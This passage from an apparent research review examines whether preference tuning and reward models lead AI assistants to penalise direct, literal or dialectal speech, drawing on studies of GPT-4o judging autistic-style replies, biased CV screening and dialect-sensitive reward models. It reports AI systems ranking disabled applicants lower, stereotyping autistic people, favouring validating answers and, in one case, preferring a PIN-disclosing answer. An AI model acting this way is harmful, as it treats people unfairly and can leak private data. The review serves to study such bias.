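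The length effect is also small in some data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports averages of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of about three words. It found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. Raters who pick a longer answer may also be rewarding its substance. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, people rated longer answers as more factual and informative. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) found words related to correctness in 49% of raters' written reasons and words related to verbosity in 31%, though some of the comments about verbosity may have been complaints.

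Raters do seem to differ in how much they like length. Chen and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, in units that adjust for how widely each person's scores vary. If those tastes follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would rate shorter answers higher, other things being equal. That is close to the invented minority of one in ten, but the figure is rough, because a method that relied on fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that the differences exist. No evidence shows that this 9% were disproportionately neurodivergent.

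Evidence about warmth is thinner. Findeis and colleagues report that PRISM participants, who mostly discussed values and controversial topics, preferred politer and less casual answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures a related quality, how far an answer validates the user's claims, preferences or view of themselves. In Anthropic's ratings, the chosen answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons, less validating in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. The lean toward validating answers was similar in Chatbot Arena, at 8.6 percentage points, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

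Excluding ties, Anthropic's raters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time. A model tuned on those choices, with the penalty and even starting odds from the worked example, would give the validating answer about 85% of the time. The Community Alignment figure of about 52% would rise to only 62%. The choice of raters and the task they are given could therefore largely determine whether a preference becomes a norm. But validation is not the same as a warm tone, and much of the preference for it appeared where the user was right and deserved agreement.

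AI judges' preferences differ somewhat from people's. Human raters in the Chatbot Arena data marked down answers that admitted uncertainty, but an AI judge favoured hedging in a dataset of questions about images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared answers of similar length and found 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", in those the judge preferred. Hedges are sometimes the accurate way to describe an unclear picture. But if AI judges also favour hedging in ordinary conversation, a developer who replaces human raters with them could penalise blunt statements that people would have liked.

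AI judges can also exaggerate tastes they share with people. Findeis and colleagues compared experts, non-experts and the model GPT-4 Turbo on the same 10,000 conversations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the preference for wordier answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. On average, these correlated at 0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. Some of a reward model's preferences may therefore be errors rather than majority tastes.

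Rubrics can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

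*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites 2025 research finding that human preference data favours familiar text, a tendency the researchers called typicality bias. If raters mark down wording because it is unusual, they will mark down atypical expression whether it is blunt, very literal or unusually detailed. Some of that penalty would be deserved, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also notes that text to which a model assigns a low probability is often defective. A reward model trained on the raters' choices could have trouble distinguishing unusual sentences from bad ones.

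## How do finished assistants judge direct and literal speech?

If preference tuning teaches an assistant to mark down unsoftened wording, the assistant should also do so when it judges what other people write. One study has tested this with direct and literal speech. Several other studies are similar, but most varied whether a person had a disability and kept the person's wording the same.

An assistant that faults a blunt reply from an anonymous speaker is judging style, and only this kind of judgement directly tests the claim about atypical expression. An assistant that ranks an applicant lower because of an autism-related award is judging a label, and the applicant may write like everyone else. An assistant that makes the autistic characters in its stories lonely is portraying a group, not judging anyone's message. An assistant could do any of these without the others.

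### Three hundred short exchanges

Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, asked GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, to judge 300 two-message exchanges. The second speaker always replied in the direct or literal way that many autistic people prefer. One hundred exchanges involved an indirect request, 100 involved a figure of speech, and 100 involved a remark that could sound blunt.

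GPT-4o drafted the exchanges, and an autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised them. In one exchange, a speaker asks whether the other person checked if there are any tickets left, and the other person replies, "Yes, I checked." In another, someone says "His words cut like a knife" and the other person asks whether anyone is bleeding. In one of the blunt exchanges, a person thinking of taking up photography hears that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up.

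The researchers showed GPT-4o one exchange at a time. They gave it the role of a communication expert and asked who needed to improve their communication. GPT-4o could name either speaker, both or neither, and had to explain its answer. The researchers then repeated the test with three other prompts. One added a sentence saying that one of the speakers was autistic, but not which one. Another added a sentence telling GPT-4o to take "a neurodiversity-informed stance", and the third added both sentences. GPT-4o gave 1,200 verdicts across the four prompts.

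| GPT-4o said only the direct or literal speaker should improve | No context | One speaker is autistic | Neurodiversity-informed stance | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Figures of speech | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Bluntness | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were "neither". GPT-4o hardly ever named the first speaker and rarely named both, although under Milton's double empathy thesis, both people would be responsible for many of these misunderstandings.

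GPT-4o judged the same exchanges under every prompt, so the researchers compared each pair of prompts with the Stuart–Maxwell test, which is designed for paired answers in more than two categories. It tests whether the overall split among the four possible answers changed by more than chance would explain. Because there were many comparisons, they applied a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance.

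Adding both sentences changed the verdicts significantly for all three kinds of exchange. For figures of speech, the test statistic was 75.00, the value it would have if 75 verdicts switched from the literal speaker to "neither" and none switched back. For bluntness, the sentence about neurodiversity made a significant difference on its own, but the sentence about autism did not (p = 0.118). GPT-4o's verdicts therefore depended heavily on the prompt, though these tests can't show whether any of them was unfair.

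### The reasons GPT-4o gave

The researchers also analysed at least a quarter of the explanations from each condition. When the prompt gave no context, GPT-4o's criticisms were about manners and usefulness. Its explanations described literal answers to indirect requests as "technically correct" but "unhelpful". They described blunt replies as dismissive and lacking in empathy, much as Lambert labelled the shorter answer to the panicking presenter "low-empathy".

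GPT-4o sometimes treated a literal reading of a figure of speech as deliberate and called the speaker sarcastic. In one case, this led it to excuse the reply. Told that a woman has a sharp tongue, the second speaker asks whether she should be careful not to cut herself, and GPT-4o called the question "witty". GPT-4o could therefore accept a literal question that it took as a joke, though it would have counted the same question as a failure if it had taken it as sincere.

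None of these complaints is medical. Medical language appeared after the researchers mentioned autism, when GPT-4o wrote that one literal reply suggested "a difficulty in understanding figurative language, which can be a characteristic of autism". It did not recommend that the other person speak more plainly. In other explanations, it treated the first speaker as autistic and wrote that this person needed a fuller or gentler answer. GPT-4o usually recommended that the direct speaker change, regardless of which speaker it treated as autistic.

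But mentioning autism also made the verdicts more lenient overall, much as a diagnosis raised people's ratings of autistic job candidates. GPT-4o's explanations described the behaviour partly as a symptom and partly as a difference. Some described directness as a "different, yet valid" way of communicating, most often when the prompt included both sentences.

### Is this a bias against direct speech?

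Some of GPT-4o's criticisms were reasonable. A person who hears "Yes, I checked" still doesn't know whether there are any tickets. In GPT-4o's original draft, the second speaker said that there were tickets left. The revision was a clearer example of literal interpretation, but it made the reply less useful, and someone could prefer the fuller answer without having anything against literal people.

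The blunt replies raise a similar problem, because the remark about the failed painting phase would discourage most people, including many autistic people. GPT-4o accepted some replies that were direct but not discouraging, such as one turning down a trip to the beach because the speaker didn't enjoy sand or the ocean. It objected when a speaker told someone who hoped to learn chess that most people lose interest fast. Part of the 77% therefore reflects a rule against discouraging people, which many direct speakers would share. This could also explain why GPT-4o still faulted 53% of the blunt speakers when the prompt included both sentences, compared with 1% of those who took a figure of speech literally.

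The design makes the baseline figures hard to interpret. Asking a "communication expert" who needs to improve invites criticism, even with "neither" among the options. The direct speaker also always spoke second, and GPT-4o might fault second speakers more often whatever they say. The researchers included no exchanges with a conventional reply to test for this. Because GPT-4o also drafted the exchanges, it may have written replies that it would already rate as poor communication. The revisions by autistic people reduce that risk, but only three people made them.

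The drop from 76% to 1% is also less impressive than it looks, because an instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance almost gives GPT-4o the answer. The drop does show that GPT-4o could follow such an instruction, but a user would have to think of giving it.

Most importantly, no people rated the same exchanges. Ordinary people might have faulted the direct speaker in half of them or nearly all, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o was harsher than the people whose ratings trained it. It also doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's verdicts autistic people would agree with.

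The figures of speech are the best evidence of a norm. Someone who takes a figure of speech literally and asks whether anyone is bleeding isn't insulting anyone or withholding anything. Yet by default GPT-4o faulted the literal speaker three times out of four, and it almost never suggested that the other person could have been plainer. It was applying the majority's convention to people who speak differently. The evidence on bluntness is weaker, because the replies mix directness with unkindness.

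### Couples in conflict

In a second phase, Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 conversations between married people on topics such as refusing to do agreed household chores. In a separate request, they asked it to make one spouse autistic, rewrite the conversation to match and explain its choice. The autistic spouses tended to miss how their partners felt, use short sentences and apologise. GPT-4o described their reasoning as clear and practical, but often presented this as a lack of feeling. It generally described their partners as open and eager to find a solution. In one explanation, it suggested that an autistic spouse had broken a laptop on impulse because of overwhelming feelings.

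The researchers conclude that GPT-4o blamed autistic people for causing conflict, but they had told it to write conversations in which one spouse was "clearly at fault", and their second prompt repeated that one of them might be. A random choice would have put the autistic spouse at fault in about half of the conversations. The researchers say that GPT-4o often attributed bad behaviour to autism, but they don't report how many of the 50 spouses at fault were autistic. They also asked it to compare how the spouses communicated to explain why one was autistic and the other was not, which more or less requires a list of differences. This phase shows which stereotypes GPT-4o used when it had to portray an autistic person, but it adds little to the evidence on how GPT-4o judges a communication style.

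### Job applicants with a disability

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested whether a label alone could change a judgement. They used the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student research job. They made versions of the CV that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. In each version, all four items related to one disability or to disability in general, and together they made up less than 7% of the text. GPT-4 compared each version ten times with a CV that left the four items out.

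The longer CV was stronger because it had everything in the other and more, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 comparisons. The version with autism-related achievements never came first. The deafness version came first once, the depression and cerebral palsy versions twice each, and the blindness and general disability versions five times each. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it rated them as tied seven times out of ten. They also checked that it did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

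GPT-4's reasons were sometimes plainly wrong. It wrote that the applicant with an autism-related leadership award showed less emphasis on leadership than the applicant without one. It also tended to treat disability-related achievements as diversity work, which it then counted as a distraction from research.

The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4, which they had instructed to avoid ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and to follow principles of disability justice. It ranked the longer CV first in 37 of 60 comparisons. For autism the count rose from zero to three out of ten, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. These results come from one CV, one job and ten trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. But zero out of ten would be hard to explain if autism had not affected GPT-4's rankings. The study does not show how GPT-4 judges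 direct speech, because the applicant's style was the same throughout.

For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an invented candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The disabled candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. The researchers checked an AI judge against 165 conversations labelled by people, then used it to look for eight kinds of harm. The judge found at least one kind in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity.

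The 99.7% figure counts every conversation that contained at least one of the eight harms, and the definitions are broad. They cover the remark that with the right tools disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", which a well-meaning manager planning adjustments might make. The managers were also likely to discuss the disability because the prompt stated it along with the candidate's age and experience. Some of the labels behind the 43.3% figure are probably mistakes, because most of the definitions require a disability or another marginalised identity and those profiles included none. The comparison still shows a large difference in how the managers talked, though not in whether they hired the candidate.

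Autistic candidates received more exaggerated praise than the others. Gemini 2.5 credited autistic people with intense focus and pattern recognition, and imagined a developer "who writes bug-free code". This is a stereotype, but not the deficit that the medical model would predict. The candidates never spoke in these conversations, so their style of expression could not have affected what the managers said.

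### Advice to users who say they are autistic

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* tested how a user's mention of being autistic affects the advice they get. The researchers turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks, and collected 345,000 answers from six models to prompts with and without that mention.

On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation when the user mentioned autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate rose the most, from 15.5% to 74.4%. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, confronting a stranger or trying something new.

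Two of the dilemmas were about directness. In one, the user dislikes a friend's new boyfriend and must choose between honesty and feigned enthusiasm. In the other, the user has noticed a small mistake in a colleague's presentation and must choose between correcting it and staying silent. Mentioning autism barely changed the advice in either case. On a scale where 0 means no change, the gap was at most 0.06, compared with 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice on invitations. So the models treated autistic users as people who should avoid stress, but did not treat their honesty as a special problem. The audit doesn't show how the models would have judged a blunt remark the user had already made.

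### Do assistants read illness into unusual messages?

An assistant could take a medical view more literally, by treating an intense or oddly worded message as a sign of illness or crisis. Someone who writes six agitated paragraphs about a cancelled train might be given a helpline number instead of the timetable they wanted. No one seems to have published measurements of how often this happens to neurodivergent users.

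The closest evidence concerns users who disclosed a diagnosis. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* cites an earlier test in which a model responded to "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that." One of the study's interviewees thought the answers to autistic users seemed to "imply the person is broken". In both cases the models were responding to the word "autistic", not to an unusual way of writing.

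In the study of short exchanges, GPT-4o linked a speaker's style to a diagnosis only after the researchers had told it that one speaker was autistic. The explanations the researchers quote from the prompt without context mention rudeness, misunderstanding and sarcasm, but no disorder. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o did not readily diagnose strangers from a literal remark. The study did not include long or distressed messages, so we can infer little from it about how GPT-4o judges those.

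Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and miss signs of illness. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a conference poster about autistic users of ChatGPT, lists reinforcing delusional thinking among the risks to their well-being. Making an assistant slower to suspect illness might therefore help the person with the cancelled train but harm someone who was losing touch with reality. A useful measurement would have to count both kinds of error.

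### Can models recognise a prejudiced remark?

An assistant that faults direct speech might still object when someone insults an autistic person. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, researchers collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from social media, and 25 other comments. Four language models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated how ableist the comments were on a ten-point scale.

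| Who rated the comments | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Three of the four models rated the ableist comments closer to disabled people's average than to non-disabled people's, which counts against the idea that training gives every model the views of the non-disabled majority. Only Gemini Flash rated those comments lower than both groups did. Claude and Llama rated comments that were not ableist too high, including one explaining why a particular word is a slur.

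The models were less reliable at judging how much harm a comment does. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude and Gemini all rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. One of the widest gaps was over the remark that autism is a gift because it "makes you smart", which disabled people rated 9.67 out of 10 for toxicity and GPT-4 Turbo rated 3.80. The hiring conversations contained similar praise.

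*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) bears more closely on the medical view of autism. The researchers asked four small open models whether sentences about autism were ableist. The models tended to accept sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even after being given 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic. They also often flagged the word "aspie" when autistic people used it about themselves. The researchers conclude that the models were matching keywords and missing the context.

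This is some of the clearest evidence that models treat medical language about autism as neutral. Whether that is an error depends on the definition of ableism, since clinicians also describe autism in terms of deficits and many would not accept that doing so is ableist. The researchers don't report how often the models did this, and the models were far smaller than the ones behind leading assistants. Most importantly, a model can accept "deficit" as a word for autism without rating a sentence lower for being direct.

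### Autistic characters

In *As an Autistic Person Myself*, Park, Min and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 invent three characters, choose one to be autistic and explain the choice. In 800 trials, it chose a male character 72% of the time, which the researchers note is close to the male-to-female ratio of about three to one among autistic people.

That comparison understates the skew toward male characters. In half of the trials, all three characters had the same gender, so GPT-3.5 could not choose between genders. Excluding these 200 all-male and 200 all-female trials leaves 400 mixed ones, in which it must have chosen a male character 376 times, or 94%. It also favoured characters with technical jobs.

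The researchers studied 200 of the explanations closely. GPT-3.5 often praised diversity while describing the autistic character as socially awkward, easily overwhelmed or dependent on support. It wrote that one character "could still thrive" with proper support. In a follow-up, *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play autistic and non-autistic characters who worked on group tasks and answered interview questions. They again found that it treated autistic people as socially dependent.

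These portrayals are closer to the medical model than GPT-4o's criticism of blunt replies is, because they place the difficulty in the autistic person. But the researchers asked for autistic characters, which a model can only base on what it has learned about autism. A stereotyped character is therefore poor evidence of how the same model would treat a direct email from someone who never mentions a diagnosis.

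### How old are the models?

| Study | What the models did | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | Judged a style, then portrayed autistic spouses | GPT-4o, May 2024 version |
| Glazko and colleagues | Judged a label on a CV | GPT-4 |
| Phutane and colleagues | Wrote about labelled job candidates | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B |
| *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* | Advised users with and without a label | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 |
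| *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* | Rated remarks about disabled people | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Flash, Llama 3.1 |
| Rizvi and colleagues | Classified sentences about autism | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek 7B |
| Park and colleagues (2025) | Portrayed autistic characters | GPT-3.5 |

Newer models have replaced all of these. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already out of date, partly because GPT-4 cost much more. Even the advice audit, which appeared in January 2026, used models from 2024 and 2025.

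Nobody seems to have repeated the test of short exchanges on a model released in 2026, so the figures of 69%, 76% and 77% describe one version of GPT-4o and may not hold for any assistant now in wide use. The figures for current assistants could be much higher or lower. Adding two sentences took GPT-4o from 76% to 1% on figures of speech, and developers routinely give their assistants much longer standing instructions.

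## Does the norm come from the ratings or from earlier training?

GPT-4o often faulted people who took figures of speech literally, but that doesn't show at which stage of training it learned to do so. Before anyone rated its answers, it had processed a vast amount of text in which people call blunt remarks rude and describe autism as a disorder. Developers also train a model on examples of good answers, and the people who write those examples have their own ideas of what is polite. A finished assistant has been through both of these stages as well as the ratings, so testing it alone can't show which of them produced the habit.

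If the norm comes from the ratings, a developer could change it by changing the raters or their instructions. If it comes from the text used in earlier training, more varied raters would have to undo something the model has already learned, and they might not succeed.

### Bias that no rater put there

In *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, Brandsen and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language encoders, programs that turn words and sentences into lists of numbers so a computer can compare their meanings. They measured how closely the encoders associated terms for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder with words for danger, disease and badness, and found generally high levels of bias. Words related to autism had a negative association with honesty, although many people consider honesty a common strength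 of autistic people. Many sentences such as "I have autism" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

Preference tuning can't explain most of these results. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a research review, lists the encoders in a table. Nine were small models built to compare sentences, and another was OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Their developers did not train them on ratings of AI answers.

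The link with disease is fairly literally a medical view, and it is unsurprising given how much of the text about autism is clinical. But Brandsen and colleagues tested terms and descriptions, not ways of speaking. Their study is good evidence that ordinary text can produce a bias against the label, but it provides little evidence about where a bias against atypical ways of speaking comes from.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

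Three kinds of experiment could show whether ratings contribute.

1. **Test the same model before and after preference tuning.** If it marks down direct speech only afterwards, tuning is responsible. The earlier version should already have learned from example answers, or the experiment will mix the effects of two stages.
2. **Give a reward model matched pairs.** The two answers should reply to the same request and differ only in style. A lower score for the direct one would show that tuning pushes assistants away from directness. But a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so its taste could still come from earlier training.
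3. **Train copies of one model on different people's ratings.** If the copies of autistic and non-autistic raters judge direct speech differently, the raters made the difference. The experiment also needs copies trained on random halves of a single group, to show how much copies differ by chance.

Nobody seems to have run any of these on neurodivergent communication. Researchers have run versions of them on hedging, politeness, emotional tone and dialect.

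### Hedging, from the raters to the assistant

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares the wording of three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, one from each stage of training: one with only its initial training, one that had also learned from examples, and one that had been through RLHF. The first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF model used more expressions of certainty.

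The researchers then tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the rated answers that had trained the model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of those rejected and 4.47% of those chosen. The preference against doubt was slight in the data and strong in the reward model, but the reward model was scoring short stock phrases, while the raters had judged whole answers.

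No one has assembled a chain of evidence like this for atypical expression. The result also fits poorly with the claim about ratings, because here raters favoured plain statements. Newer reward models show the same pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every model tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

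Someone who states facts without "perhaps" would do well under this standard. But a rater could easily dislike "I think it's Paris", which expresses doubt about a fact, and still like "I was just wondering if you could resend this", which protects the reader's feelings.

### Politeness and the starting model

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that second kind of softening. In one of its scenes, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is told the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight options. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is an indirect way to be both truthful and kind. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to informing the listener and how much to pleasing them.

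One study tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two different sets of ratings and tested them repeatedly during training. One set was Anthropic's human ratings, and the other was UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. Both models put more weight on pleasing the listener after training on Anthropic's ratings than after UltraFeedback. This is the best evidence that preference data can change how direct a model is.

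The starting model seemed to matter more than the ratings. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, whichever ratings the researchers used, and the two did not converge. But Alibaba and Meta had already used preference tuning on these versions, so some of the difference between the models could come from older ratings.

Reward models can also keep preferences from earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

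The researchers then trained reward models from Gemma and Llama, using the same ratings and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others. Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way before either had learned from example answers.

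One-word answers about values are very different from tone. Christian and colleagues themselves write that preference tuning handles style and tone effectively, in contrast to these deeper values. If they are right, ratings probably influence softened speech more than they influence one-word answers like "Love" and "Freedom".

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that early training had the most influence on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. They swapped the example answers used to train different models. Models with the same early training had more similar biases than models that shared only the examples. They did not swap ratings, so their result supports the role of early training but doesn't measure what raters add.

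### The same model with different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then tuned separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings improved on emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, copies trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than copies trained on men's.

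This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's emotional tone, though only modestly. The material was unusual, because all the requests concerned gender and the answers came from a model without safety filters. The researchers did not compare disabled and non-disabled raters, but their design would work for comparing autistic and non-autistic raters, and would test the claim about ratings better than any study of a finished assistant.

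### Dialect in reward models

Dialect is the closest case in which researchers have tested reward models on a minority's use of language. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. Other people often treat it as incorrect or offensive, much as they might treat a blunt email as bad manners.

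One study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Software rewrote the requests and answers in African American Language, using rules for grammar and for spelling words as speakers pronounce them. Speakers had checked these rules in earlier projects.

All 17 models agreed less often with the recorded preferences after the rewriting, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer giving a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

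The researchers also scored the same answer in both varieties. Every model scored the mainstream English version higher, even when the request was in African American Language. For those requests, the gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A developer who used these reward models would train an assistant to answer in mainstream English whichever variety the user wrote in.

Results differed on text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with a mainstream translation, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no request attached and did not resemble AI answers, which could explain part of the change. Also, software had rewritten mainstream text in the first set, while people had rewritten African American text in the second, so the lower scores may partly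 reflect awkward rewriting. Speakers rated the output of the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

Three of the 17 models also allow a before-and-after comparison, because their developers tuned them directly on rated pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their scores are based on how much more likely a text is under the tuned model than under the untuned one, so they measure what tuning changed. With requests in African American Language, tuning moved all three models towards mainstream answers, by 0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations. On the human-written pairs, it moved all three the other way, by 0.14 to 0.49 standard deviations. Preference tuning clearly affected how these models treated dialect, but not in a consistent direction.

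Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower partly because preference data contains so little African American Language. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the data.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, August 2026) also looked for bias at earlier stages of training. All nine models tested before they had learned from example answers gave lower probabilities to reasoning problems in African American Language than in standard English, on average by a factor of about 1.75 per word or word fragment. Some unequal treatment therefore exists before any rater is involved.

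One possible cause is the way models split unfamiliar spellings into fragments. Elle fed text to nine finished models one character at a time so that all spellings were split the same way. The gap in correct answers widened for five models and narrowed for four, so splitting does not seem to be the main cause.

Elle then examined ten reward models. Each scored the same correct answer to a problem written once in standard English and once in African American Language. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two versions, but which version scored higher depended on the task.

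| Type of problem | Average score gap | Dialect with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | African American Language |
| Planning | −0.14 | African American Language |

The direction of the dialect bias also differed between two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the original version favoured standard English by 0.41, while the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version favoured African American Language by 0.19. Elle concludes that reward models do not simply inherit a fixed dialect bias from the underlying model. This fits the findings of Christian and colleagues, a team that included Elle, if some preferences persist through training better than others.

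These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Comparisons train a reward model on the difference in score between two answers to the same request. Elle compared the scores of one answer under two different requests, and nothing in that training makes those scores equal. Preference tuning also depends on differences between answers to the same request, so a reward model could score every answer to a dialect question 0.4 lower without changing the assistant. The test by Mire and colleagues that kept the request the same and changed the answer is more relevant to what an assistant learns.

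Elle also had reward models score single words and word fragments as candidates for "the greatest thing ever". Words and fragments found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts. But examples like "lil" and "Calculate" differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the scores are weak evidence about dialect itself. Elle didn't train any models and says the experiments can't be used to identify when in training the disparities arise.

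### From dialect to neurodivergent style

The design of the dialect studies is more useful here than their numbers. A researcher could test whether a reward model prefers the direct or the softened version of the same answer. The reversal on human-written text is a reason to use versions that people wrote, because software that makes text blunter could also make it worse.

Pairs are harder to match for neurodivergent style than for dialect. Speakers of a dialect share rules that let a researcher change the form of a sentence and keep its meaning, but neurodivergent people have no common grammar. One person may write three words where another writes three paragraphs, so directness, literalness and detail would each need their own pairs. Changing any of them can also change what the reader learns, as with the reply "Yes, I checked" to the question about tickets.

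The causes may differ too. African American Language is hard for models to predict because its spellings and grammar are rare in their training data. A bias against unfamiliar text might affect someone who describes a location by map coordinates, but it would probably not affect someone who is merely blunt, because a message like "This figure is wrong. Send the correct one" uses ordinary words and grammar. A penalty for bluntness would have to come from a social judgement, in the ratings or in the earlier training text.

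In both cases, the minority may want the assistant to answer in the majority's style. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. Similarly, the autistic people who liked warm answers were not asking an assistant to imitate blunt speech. The harm is clearer when an assistant misreads what people write or marks it down.

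### What the rewriting study can support

Most research on disability has tested only finished models. *AccessEval* (2025), for example, compares models' answers to questions with and without a mention of disability. On two measures of tone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o's answers scored lower when the question mentioned disability in 51% to 59% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 50% if there were no ties. No published study seems to make the same comparison before and after preference tuning.

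Rizvi and colleagues go further than most by naming alignment training as the cause. They had seven models write neurotypical and autistic versions of the same Reddit sentences, and their main evidence is a gap of 0.019 between the two versions in shared wording, measured by ROUGE-1.

The researchers call the difference in wording small but consistent. Some of it comes from outputs that weren't rewrites. For the autistic voice, Mistral NeMo often produced only the label "Rewritten Sentence:", and its score for shared words was 0.008. If each model supplied about a seventh of the pairs, a gap of 0.13 in Mistral NeMo alone would account for the whole average difference.

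It isn't clear what Mistral NeMo did with the neurotypical voice. The researchers say it wrote coherent paraphrases, but they also report a similarity of 0.859 between its autistic and neurotypical outputs, which would be surprising if one set were mostly empty.

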